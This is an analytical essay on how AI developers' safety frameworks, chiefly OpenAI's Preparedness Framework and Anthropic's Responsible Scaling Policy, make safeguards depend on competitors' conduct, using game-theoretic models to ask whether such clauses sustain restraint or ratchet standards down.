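# Safety clauses that depend on competitors: do they hold AI developers to restraint or lower every developer's standard?

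## AI developers' safety frameworks and the basic games

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. Several of these companies publish a document, usually called a frontier safety framework, explaining how they will look for dangerous abilities in their models and which safeguards they will apply if they find any. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as filters against misuse, limits on access, monitoring, and security for the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model).

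Some developers also include competitor-conditional clauses, which make their safeguards depend on what rival developers do. These clauses might keep developers careful, since each knows that the others will react if it cuts corners, or they might let all developers drop to the standard of the least careful. Judging which outcome is more likely requires some knowledge of game theory and of how the frameworks operate.

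### What the frameworks contain

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an early 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI. Governments encouraged companies to adopt frameworks. Sixteen developers signed a voluntary promise to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. Most of the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous models.

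A framework works through if-then commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model can do, and the "then" is a safeguard that the company promises to have in place once a model reaches that threshold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, one threshold is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models past that point, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections, including automated filters that are hard to trick, exemptions from those filters only for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. The company thus commits to burdensome measures before it is tempted to skip them, and has to carry them out only when a model is dangerous enough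 to need them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds for each kind of risk. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during its development as well. Bengio and colleagues describe this requirement as a halt to development until safeguards and security meet the Critical standard.

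In August 2026, while testing an upcoming model, Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not yet classified the model, but it paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Doubt was enough to trigger the "then" in the commitment. Several developers had likewise added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out a dangerous ability.

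### Who writes the framework and who judges compliance

An AI developer can also amend its own safety framework. Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". The July 2026 edition is the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Some of the changes were substantial. In February 2026, as Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic removed language that had implied it would pause if it could not keep risks at acceptable levels, though it kept its existing safeguards. By August it had also revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). That same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its own framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier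 RL Training*.

Whether a model has reached a threshold can be a close call, and the company that would bear the consequences makes it. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if, among other conditions, the pace of AI progress doubles. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article to treat with some caution because a bot co-wrote it, describes how Anthropic applied this threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on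 what it expects from future models. Outsiders cannot properly check that judgement because some of the forecasts behind it remain confidential.

Companies also judge for themselves whether they have met the goals they set. In February 2026 Anthropic undertook to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters that would do at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company ran the comparison, declared the goal complete in October, ahead of schedule, and removed it from the list. That judgement may well be right.

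One outside check is a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, a narrower question than whether its models are safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the bodies that may review such decisions. California law now imposes transparency requirements on frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess the effect of such rules and note that no standardised external audit exists. A developer that may relax its safeguards when a rival misbehaves will therefore usually be the one that decides whether the rival has misbehaved.

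### Why rivals matter

Safeguards take time, and delays are expensive in this industry. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. OpenAI also acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases.

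In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. If the gap is three months, six weeks is half of it. Safety work also competes for computing power. Anthropic said that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

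The benefit of safeguards, by contrast, goes to everyone. If somebody uses a poorly protected model to cause a catastrophe, the victims will include the customers, staff and owners of careful developers. Lesser accidents also affect other developers. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each developer therefore bears the full burden of its own safeguards but receives only part of the benefit.

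Economists call this a collective action problem, and Anthropic used the term to justify its February 2026 rewrite. It argued that the total risk depends on several developers, so if one pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. A company that wants to carry on has an obvious interest in making that argument. Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, but they agree that the problem is real.

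A developer may gain enough from being careful to cover the cost. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates and customers favour the more responsible company until its rivals copy it. His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and in the same essay he calls the competitive pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real". Anthropic has said it expects the market to reward safe systems, but it also told investors that the return on its safety spending was unclear. The kind of game the developers are in depends on how these gains compare with the costs.

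### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The decision-makers are called players, and each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number that is higher the more the player likes the outcome. An AI developer's payoff has to cover everything the company cares about, including its sales and its share of the harm from a catastrophe.

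Two developers, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, between restraint and defection. Restraint means keeping strong safeguards or slowing down, at some competitive disadvantage, and defection means dropping that restraint. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps restraint | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

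The numbers are illustrative. If both developers show restraint, both pay for safeguards, but neither falls behind and the risk of disaster stays low, so each gets 3. A lone defector gets 5 because it releases sooner and wins customers while its rival's safeguards still protect it. The rival gets 0 because it has paid for safeguards and lost sales, and it remains exposed to the defector's model. If both defect, neither gains an advantage and the risk is high, so each gets 1.

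A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. If B keeps restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 5 from defection. If B defects, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from defection. Defection is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, the same holds for B.

An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. Lone defection is not one either, because the restrained developer could move from 0 to 1 by also defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a developer that returned to restraint by itself would drop from 1 to 0. Both developers end up with 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint.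 A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

In a single round, A expects to do better by defecting, however much it trusts B. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B keeps restraint. A can then expect 3*p* from restraint and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from defection. Defection is ahead by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p* and grows as A becomes more confident in B. Each defection also hurts the other developer more than it helps the defector. When A abandons mutual restraint, it gains 2 and B loses 3; when B responds by defecting too, B gains 1 and A loses 4. The sum of the two payoffs falls from 6 to 5 to 2, even though each developer raised its own payoff when it defected.

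Two other games differ from the prisoner's dilemma only in how the players rank the outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player ranks them, from best to worst, as defecting alone, mutual restraint, mutual defection, and showing restraint alone.

In a stag hunt, each player ranks mutual restraint first, above lone defection, and the rest of the order is unchanged. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, and a player who doubts that the other will show restraint is safer defecting.

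In chicken, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each player's best outcome is to defect alone, and the second best is for both to hold back. But the worst outcome in chicken is mutual defection, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is to hold back alone. Each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so in each of the two stable outcomes one player defects while the other holds back.

Which game describes AI developers depends on facts that are hard to measure. If customers and recruits reward care as strongly as Amodei believes, developers may rank the possible outcomes as players in a stag hunt do. If mutual defection made a catastrophe very likely, their ranking would be more like that of players in chicken.

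### Mutual assurance and the ratchet

The table describes a single round, but real developers release models repeatedly and can observe at least some of what their rivals do. A developer can therefore announce in advance how it will respond, and developers do this through competitor-conditional clauses. A downward clause allows a developer to relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful. OpenAI has one that applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An upward clause requires a developer to raise its safeguards, or to delay its work, when rivals are careful. Anthropic's promise to match stronger measures by competitors is an example.

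One hypothesis is that such clauses provide mutual assurance. A developer that expects its rivals to respond has less to gain from defecting, because its advantage would last only until they did. Every developer would therefore keep its restraint, and the clauses that allow lower standards would never be used.

The rival hypothesis is a ratchet, in which safeguards fall in response to competitors but do not rise again. One developer lowers its safeguards because a competitor has been careless, or seems to have been, which gives the next developer a reason to do the same. No developer wants to be the first to restore its old safeguards, and the whole group eventually falls to the level of its least careful member.

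## What the clauses say, part by part

Whether a competitor-conditional clause leads to mutual assurance or to a ratchet depends a good deal on seven parts of its wording. The trigger is the event that brings the clause into effect, and the standard of proof is how sure the developer must be that it has happened. The response is what the developer may or must then do. If the response is to relax safeguards, the margin is how much stricter than the rival the developer promises to stay, and the floor is the minimum it will keep to, whatever rivals do. Publicity is what the developer has to tell outsiders. A return rule restores the original safeguards once the trigger has passed. OpenAI and Anthropic each left some of these parts unspecified.

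### OpenAI's permission to relax

A short section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers marginal risk, the risk that one developer's system adds to the risk other systems already pose. OpenAI reasons that a careless rival could raise the danger of severe harm so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less, in which case it "could adjust" the level of safeguards it requires. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 that may change this wording.

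The trigger is a rival that develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. It covers only OpenAI's three Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A rival's carelessness about nuclear weapons, which OpenAI puts in a separate group for further research, would not count. The announcement that OpenAI published the same day as the framework mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system. Under the framework, a model that a rival has built and keeps for its own staff could also be enough.

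One of OpenAI's four conditions is that it must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has done this. OpenAI does not explain what would count as rigorous, which evidence it would use, or whether anyone outside the company would check. Still, the condition would be hard to meet for a model that nobody outside the rival can use, so the strict standard of proof partly offsets the wide trigger.

OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment. Its announcement listed this among the things it would do "first", but the framework does not set an order, so acknowledging the change when making it would probably be enough.

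To avoid a race to the bottom, OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and to share information that supports this claim. It does not say how much more protective, so a tiny margin would do. The comparison is with the careless rival rather than the most careful developer or the industry average, so if the rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise with very few. The promise to share information appears in the framework but not in the announcement, and OpenAI does not specify whether the public would see the information or only, say, a regulator.

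The remaining condition comes closest to setting a minimum standard. OpenAI must assess that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, which leaves room for a small increase. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the condition as requiring that overall risk levels do not increase. That would be much stricter, since almost any relaxation adds some risk.

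An increase in risk looks smaller when the existing risk is higher. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's model has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing severe harm with full safeguards and a 0.3 percent chance with weaker ones. Relaxing the safeguards would add 0.2 percentage points with or without a careless rival. Without one, the risk would triple. If a rival's unprotected model already has a 2 percent chance, the total would rise from about 2.1 to 2.3 percent, or by roughly a tenth.

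A better argument for the clause than this change of scale is that people turned away by OpenAI's filters may use the rival's model instead. In that case the filters prevent little harm, and relaxing them adds little. But this argument applies only to people who misuse models deliberately and can switch between them. OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned models, which can cause harm without anyone misusing them. One company's misaligned model does not make another's any less dangerous, so those risks add up. OpenAI does not restrict the clause to misuse, so its staff would have to draw this distinction themselves when they assess the overall risk.

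The response applies only to the capability area in which the rival was careless. A rival's poorly protected biology model would give OpenAI no reason to relax its cybersecurity safeguards. It is unclear whether the clause also covers the protection of model weights, because OpenAI mostly lists safeguards and security controls separately but in one place uses "safeguards" for both. This ambiguity matters most for AI self-improvement, where security controls are all that OpenAI requires at the High level.

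It is also unclear how the clause would work at the Critical level. OpenAI promises to halt development at that level until certain safeguards are in place, but in April 2025 it had not yet specified them. The clause leaves open whether OpenAI could lift its halt in response to a rival's reckless Critical model.

Finally, no rule requires OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later adds its own or withdraws its model, although OpenAI expects in general to keep improving them. Standards can ratchet downward only if such a rule is missing.

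In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, a critic who distrusts OpenAI on safety still welcomed the section. The critic doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, but thought a promise to announce the change and share evidence was better than none. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are. That seems right, and it is an advantage over a policy that a company could only break or quietly reinterpret.

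### Rivals elsewhere in OpenAI's frameworks

Quiet reinterpretation remains possible, however, because another part of the Preparedness Framework also takes rivals into account. Before a launch, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI tells the group to consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, based on a review of those that have crossed the capability thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. This step does not require rigorous confirmation, a public acknowledgement or a margin.

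OpenAI could answer that the group only checks whether a launch meets the required level, and that only the marginal-risk section can change that level. But the required level is vague. The critic complained that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk could describe the right standard for any dangerous capability. If the group decided that weaker filters were sufficient because a rival's model was already available, it would reach much the same result as under the marginal-risk section without having to meet that section's four conditions.

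A rival's release can change what OpenAI must do about a model with High capability in biology, but not whether the model counts as High. OpenAI defines that threshold by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a model that gives novices dangerous help still counts as High even if another company's model gives the same help.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It contains no competitor-conditional clause. The clause in the Preparedness Framework still stands, since OpenAI intends to keep using both documents, but the governance framework may constrain it. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a covered model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough, and it makes no exception for what rivals do. The promise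 also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It could therefore set a minimum standard that the marginal-risk section lacks, though a weak one, because OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable and can amend this document too.

### The permission that Anthropic gave up

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A model could move down a level if, for example, defences against biological attacks improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But Anthropic would not count other companies' language models as part of that wider availability, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It added that a catastrophic risk from other models would not make such a risk from its own models acceptable.

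A footnote in Anthropic's policy contained a downward clause by May 2025, when version 2.2 took effect. The clause is probably older, because Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.2 as a minor revision to a different footnote.

The clause applied if another actor had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without measures equivalent to Anthropic's, and therefore posed a serious risk to the world. The actor did not need to have released a model, or even finished one. Anthropic reasoned that the risk it added would then be small, and said it "might decide to lower" its required safeguards. This is close to the argument it had rejected in 2023, although the earlier question was how to classify a model, not which safeguards to apply.

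Anthropic promised that if it used this permission, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It did not promise to meet any particular standard of evidence when confirming the rival's conduct, or to stay more careful than the rival.

The footnote was part of the rule for amending the policy, which added some of the requirements the footnote lacked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, would have to propose a change, and the board would have to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also receives Anthropic's reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would also have to publish the new text before it took effect. A reader could therefore have seen that the safeguards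 had dropped, even though the footnote required Anthropic to acknowledge only the risk.

Anthropic's standard for its safeguards against misuse could also have depended on rivals, though less visibly. One test was whether attackers could extract information that greatly increased their ability to do harm "relative to other available tools", but Anthropic did not specify whether those tools included rivals' models.

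The two downward clauses compare as follows.

| Part | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Another actor passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and poses a serious risk to the world |
| Standard of proof | Rigorous confirmation | None stated |
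| Response | "Could adjust" safeguards in that capability area | "Might decide to lower" the required safeguards |
| Margin | More protective than the rival, by an unstated amount | None |
| Floor | No meaningful increase in overall risk | None stated |
| Publicity | Acknowledge the adjustment and share information about the margin | Acknowledge the overall risk; publish the amended policy before it takes effect |
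| Return rule | None | None, but a duty to press for regulation |

OpenAI's clause is more careful than Anthropic's, but only Anthropic's included a duty to seek regulation, which would address the reason for relaxing the standard. Neither company promised to restore its original standard after relaxing it.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, dropping the footnote and changing the standard that the footnote would have relaxed. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

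Anthropic's own plan and the recommendation differ greatly for models that can automate AI research. The plan includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of Anthropic's internal AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, even with the backing of a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive.

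An appendix on competitors connects the plan to the recommendations. In version 3.4 (July 2026), Anthropic lists three scenarios in which it will do more than its plan requires because of where its competitors stand. All three are upward clauses, and their wording has not changed since version 3.0.

The scenario called "Anthropic in the lead" applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay development and deployment as needed. This commitment begins only with clear evidence, but it ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

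The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and will delay until it does. Anthropic's condition covers "all" such competitors, so the scenario does not apply if even one of them is not careful, or if Anthropic lacks strong evidence that one is.

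The "General upleveling" scenario has the weakest response. It applies if a competitor has introduced a measure that reduces risk significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could introduce it with similar or less effort or cost. It can apply even if the model is not highly capable and only one competitor has the better measure. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything. An example might be a competitor's filter that blocks more requests for help with weapons and costs no more to run.

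| Part | Anthropic in the lead | Competitors have strong safety measures | General upleveling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and no competitor will soon | All competitors with such models, now or soon, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | A competitor has a significantly better measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost |
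| Standard of proof | Clear evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Response | Will require a strong argument for safety and delay as needed | Will match or exceed competitors' risk reduction and delay as needed | Will make a significant effort to match; delay not required |
| Margin | Does not apply | None; equality is enough | None; equality is enough |
| Floor | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's own plan |
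| Publicity | None specific to the scenario | None specific to the scenario | None specific to the scenario |
| End of the duty | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever other developers do, but it describes other parts of its plan as public goals that fall short of hard commitments.

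The meaning of "highly capable" has also changed. It refers to the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has revised more than once without changing the three scenarios. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April, according to its page of versions, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers, which would be easier to achieve. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Each revision determined when the two scenarios that can require delay would start to apply.

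Once Anthropic's models meet this threshold, the scenarios that can require delay depend mainly on competitors, and both sets of conditions look hard to meet. One requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which is unlikely when the leading companies are often only a few months apart. The other requires strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained catastrophic risk, which is hard to get when companies keep much of their safety work confidential.

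Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Since April it has also stated that the scenarios do not stop it from being cautious at other times, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no scenario applies. Anthropic says it already had this freedom under version 3.0. The addition makes the policy clearer but does not oblige the company to do anything.

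### Going ahead because others have

Version 3.4 contains no permission to lower safeguards when a rival is careless. But the reasoning behind the old footnote remains in the rules for Risk Reports, the documents in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. In them, Anthropic may still argue that it should go ahead because its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems unavoidably pose.

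Anthropic must explain its decision if it finds that systems like its own impose a high absolute level of risk across the industry and it relies even partly on marginal risk to justify moving forward. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors and how this affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or developing more advanced ones. It must also list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement is weaker than the duty in the old footnote, since it calls for a report on steps taken instead of a promise to invest significantly.

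The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report themselves, but if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it. This veto is new for the Trust, which the company only had to consult before lowering its safeguards under version 2.2. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership makes the final decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee.

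This approval rule has a weak point because Anthropic does not define what counts as a major role or say who decides whether marginal risk has played one. A report could meet the duty to explain by discussing competitors at length, while the chief executive maintained that other considerations had decided the matter.

Outside reviewers could challenge such a claim. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review itself. These arrangements give Anthropic's marginal-risk argument more scrutiny than OpenAI promises for its own. But Anthropic can also use the argument in more situations, because it needs only to judge that risk across the industry is high, while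 OpenAI has to confirm that a particular rival has been careless before it can relax.

Whether this counts as a downward clause depends partly on the definition. It lets Anthropic, when other developers are taking similar risks, train or release a model at a level of risk that it might not accept if it were the only developer, but it does not relax any safeguard that the company has promised to keep. For a rival trying to predict Anthropic's behaviour, the effect may be much the same as if it did.

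### Permissions and obligations

The clauses differ in whether they permit a developer to respond to competitors or commit it to responding. OpenAI "could" relax its standard, as Anthropic once "might", whereas Anthropic now "will" delay or match if one of its scenarios applies. A permission is a poor deterrent because a rival tempted to cut corners cannot count on OpenAI to respond. If OpenAI did respond, it would have to stay more protective than the rival, so the rival would keep part of its advantage. But a permission also leaves OpenAI free to hold its standard while others drop theirs, which an automatic response would not.

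Upward and downward clauses also have different effects when a developer lacks information about its rivals. If OpenAI cannot confirm what a rival is doing, it must keep its safeguards. If Anthropic cannot find out, it lacks the evidence that would oblige it to do more, and it can carry on with its own plan. A demanding standard of proof therefore protects safeguards under a downward clause and weakens the obligation under an upward one. Much of what developers do is hidden from their competitors, so this may be the most important practical difference between the two kinds of clause.

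When the facts are known, the outcomes are more alike. Both companies would keep strong safeguards if all their rivals did. If a rival were careless, OpenAI could drop to just above that rival's level, however low that was. Anthropic would have no duty to go beyond its own plan, which it can revise but a rival cannot directly weaken.

Careful developers have less influence under these clauses than careless ones. A single reckless rival can make it possible for OpenAI to relax its standards, and can release Anthropic from its duty to match its other rivals. General upleveling is the only provision that a single careful competitor can trigger regardless of what the others do, and it does not require Anthropic to delay a release.

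## How matching can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

Anthropic suggests that promises that depend on what competitors do may help avoid an inadvertent race to the bottom, if other developers take safety seriously and can show outsiders that they do. The illustrative payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are enough to work out when such promises would provide mutual assurance. Each developer gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

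### The head start

Suppose that B keeps its restraint for as long as A does, and defects after a delay if A defects. The head start, *h*, is the share of the contest that passes before B responds. A earns at a rate of 5 during the head start and 1 afterwards, for a total of 5*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + 4*h*. It would have earned 3 by keeping its restraint. Restraint is therefore A's best response to a restrained B if 1 + 4*h* is no more than 3, so *h* must be at most 1/2. If B takes more than half the contest to respond, A gains by defecting even though it knows that B will follow.

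B earns 0 while A is ahead and 1 afterwards, for a total of 1 − *h*. B would have earned 1 by defecting from the beginning, so defection is still the best response to defection. With a head start of 0.25, the payoffs are as follows.

| | B keeps restraint unless A defects | B defects at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps restraint unless B defects** | 3, 3 | 0.75, 2 |
| **A defects at once** | 2, 0.75 | 1, 1 |

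Matching cuts the payoff for lone defection from 5 to 2 and leaves the payoff for mutual restraint at 3. Each developer now prefers mutual restraint to lone defection, which makes mutual restraint an equilibrium and turns the game into a stag hunt. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because a developer that returned to restraint alone would drop from 1 to 0.75.

What A should do depends on what it expects of B. Let *p* again be A's estimate of the probability that B starts with restraint. A can expect 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*) from restraint and (1 + 4*h*)*p* + (1 − *p*) from defection. Restraint is at least as good when

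*p* ≥ *h* / (2 − 3*h*).

If *h* is 0.25, A should show restraint as long as it believes B will do the same with a probability of at least 0.2. The required probability rises to 0.5 if *h* is 0.4, and to 1 if *h* is 0.5. Without matching, no amount of trust is enough. A quick response therefore reduces both the temptation to defect and the trust that restraint requires, but some trust is still needed, and unclear signals about what rivals are doing can destroy it.

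The head start *h* is a share of what is at stake, which may differ a lot from a share of time. A two-month lead might matter little if customers switch back easily. But if the defector can use its new model to speed up its research, those two months might settle the contest, and *h* would be close to 1. The head start also grows with the time rivals take to notice the defection.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival makes matching less effective as a deterrent. Suppose a rival that defects keeps an extra payoff of *k* after OpenAI responds, because OpenAI still has stronger safeguards. Restraint is then the rival's best response only if the head start *h* is at most (2 − *k*) / (4 − *k*). When *k* is 1, the longest head start that still deters the rival falls from a half to a third, and when *k* is 2, any head start is too long.

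### Would the developer have matched anyway?

In this derivation, B's response deters A, and B does not need a clause to respond. Once A has defected in a prisoner's dilemma, B raises its own payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too. A developer with no published policy would do the same, and a rival that understood the game would expect it. The clause would then change nobody's incentives, and rivals would learn from it only what they could have worked out themselves.

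A downward clause matters more if the developer would otherwise have promised to keep its safeguards whatever happens. Rivals that believed such a promise could defect and earn 5 for the whole contest, and the clause takes away that certainty. But unconditional promises may not bind a company for long. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because it feared having to pause alone, which it said had "not yet arisen". A company that rewrites its policy because it fears rivals will be careless would presumably also do so once they were.

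The wording could still shorten the head start, since a company that has reserved the right to relax does not need to amend its policy first. It also makes relaxing less embarrassing, which helps deter a careless rival but makes it easier for the company to relax when it has misjudged the rival or simply wants to.

Under the same payoffs, a clause that only permits a response, such as OpenAI's, deters a rival less than a commitment to respond would. Suppose a rival thinks OpenAI will respond with probability *m*. The rival expects 1 + 4*h* if OpenAI responds and 5 if it does not, so it does better by defecting unless *m*(1 − *h*) is at least 1/2. To be deterred, the rival must think a response at least two-thirds likely if the head start *h* is 0.25, and at least five-sixths likely if it is 0.4. Even an instant response would not deter a rival that puts the chance of a response below one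 half.

OpenAI probably did not intend a threat, since its argument for the clause does not mention deterrence. The clause makes more sense as insurance against having to keep strong safeguards that no longer help. Such insurance might make a company more willing to adopt strict safeguards, but that benefit would not depend on changing any rival's behaviour.

### When matching hurts the developer that does it

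Self-interest makes B's response believable only if B gains by matching A. If B relaxes its safeguards, it adds a second poorly protected system to the one A has already released. Suppose the payoff of 1 for mutual defection leaves out this added danger, which raises the probability of a catastrophe by *q*. Each developer would lose *L* in a catastrophe. By matching A, B gains 1 but takes on an expected loss of *qL*, so it comes out ahead only if *qL* is less than 1.

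If *L* is 100 and B's relaxation adds half a percentage point of risk, B still comes out ahead by 0.5. If it adds two percentage points, mutual defection is worth −1 to each developer, so B does better by staying careful and getting 0, and the game becomes chicken. A can work out that B will not respond, so A defects and keeps its payoff of 5.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described this difficulty as typical of threats, because people threaten to do things they would rather not do if the time came. In the example, A would earn 5*h* − (1 − *h*), or 6*h* − 1, if B carried out its threat, so A would hold back for any head start of up to two-thirds. A more dangerous response would deter A better if A believed B would carry it out, but A has less reason to believe that. Schelling's remedy was for the person making the threat to give up the freedom to back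 down. In a safety policy, that would mean binding the company to weaken its safeguards even if doing so made a catastrophe more likely, which no careful developer should want.

OpenAI's clause rules this out, at least on paper, through its condition about overall risk. If OpenAI applied that condition honestly, it would relax only when *q* was small, which is more likely for misuse than for misalignment. The clause can therefore deter rivals from carelessness about misuse, but it does little to deter carelessness about misalignment, because OpenAI has said it will not follow rivals where joint carelessness would be most dangerous.

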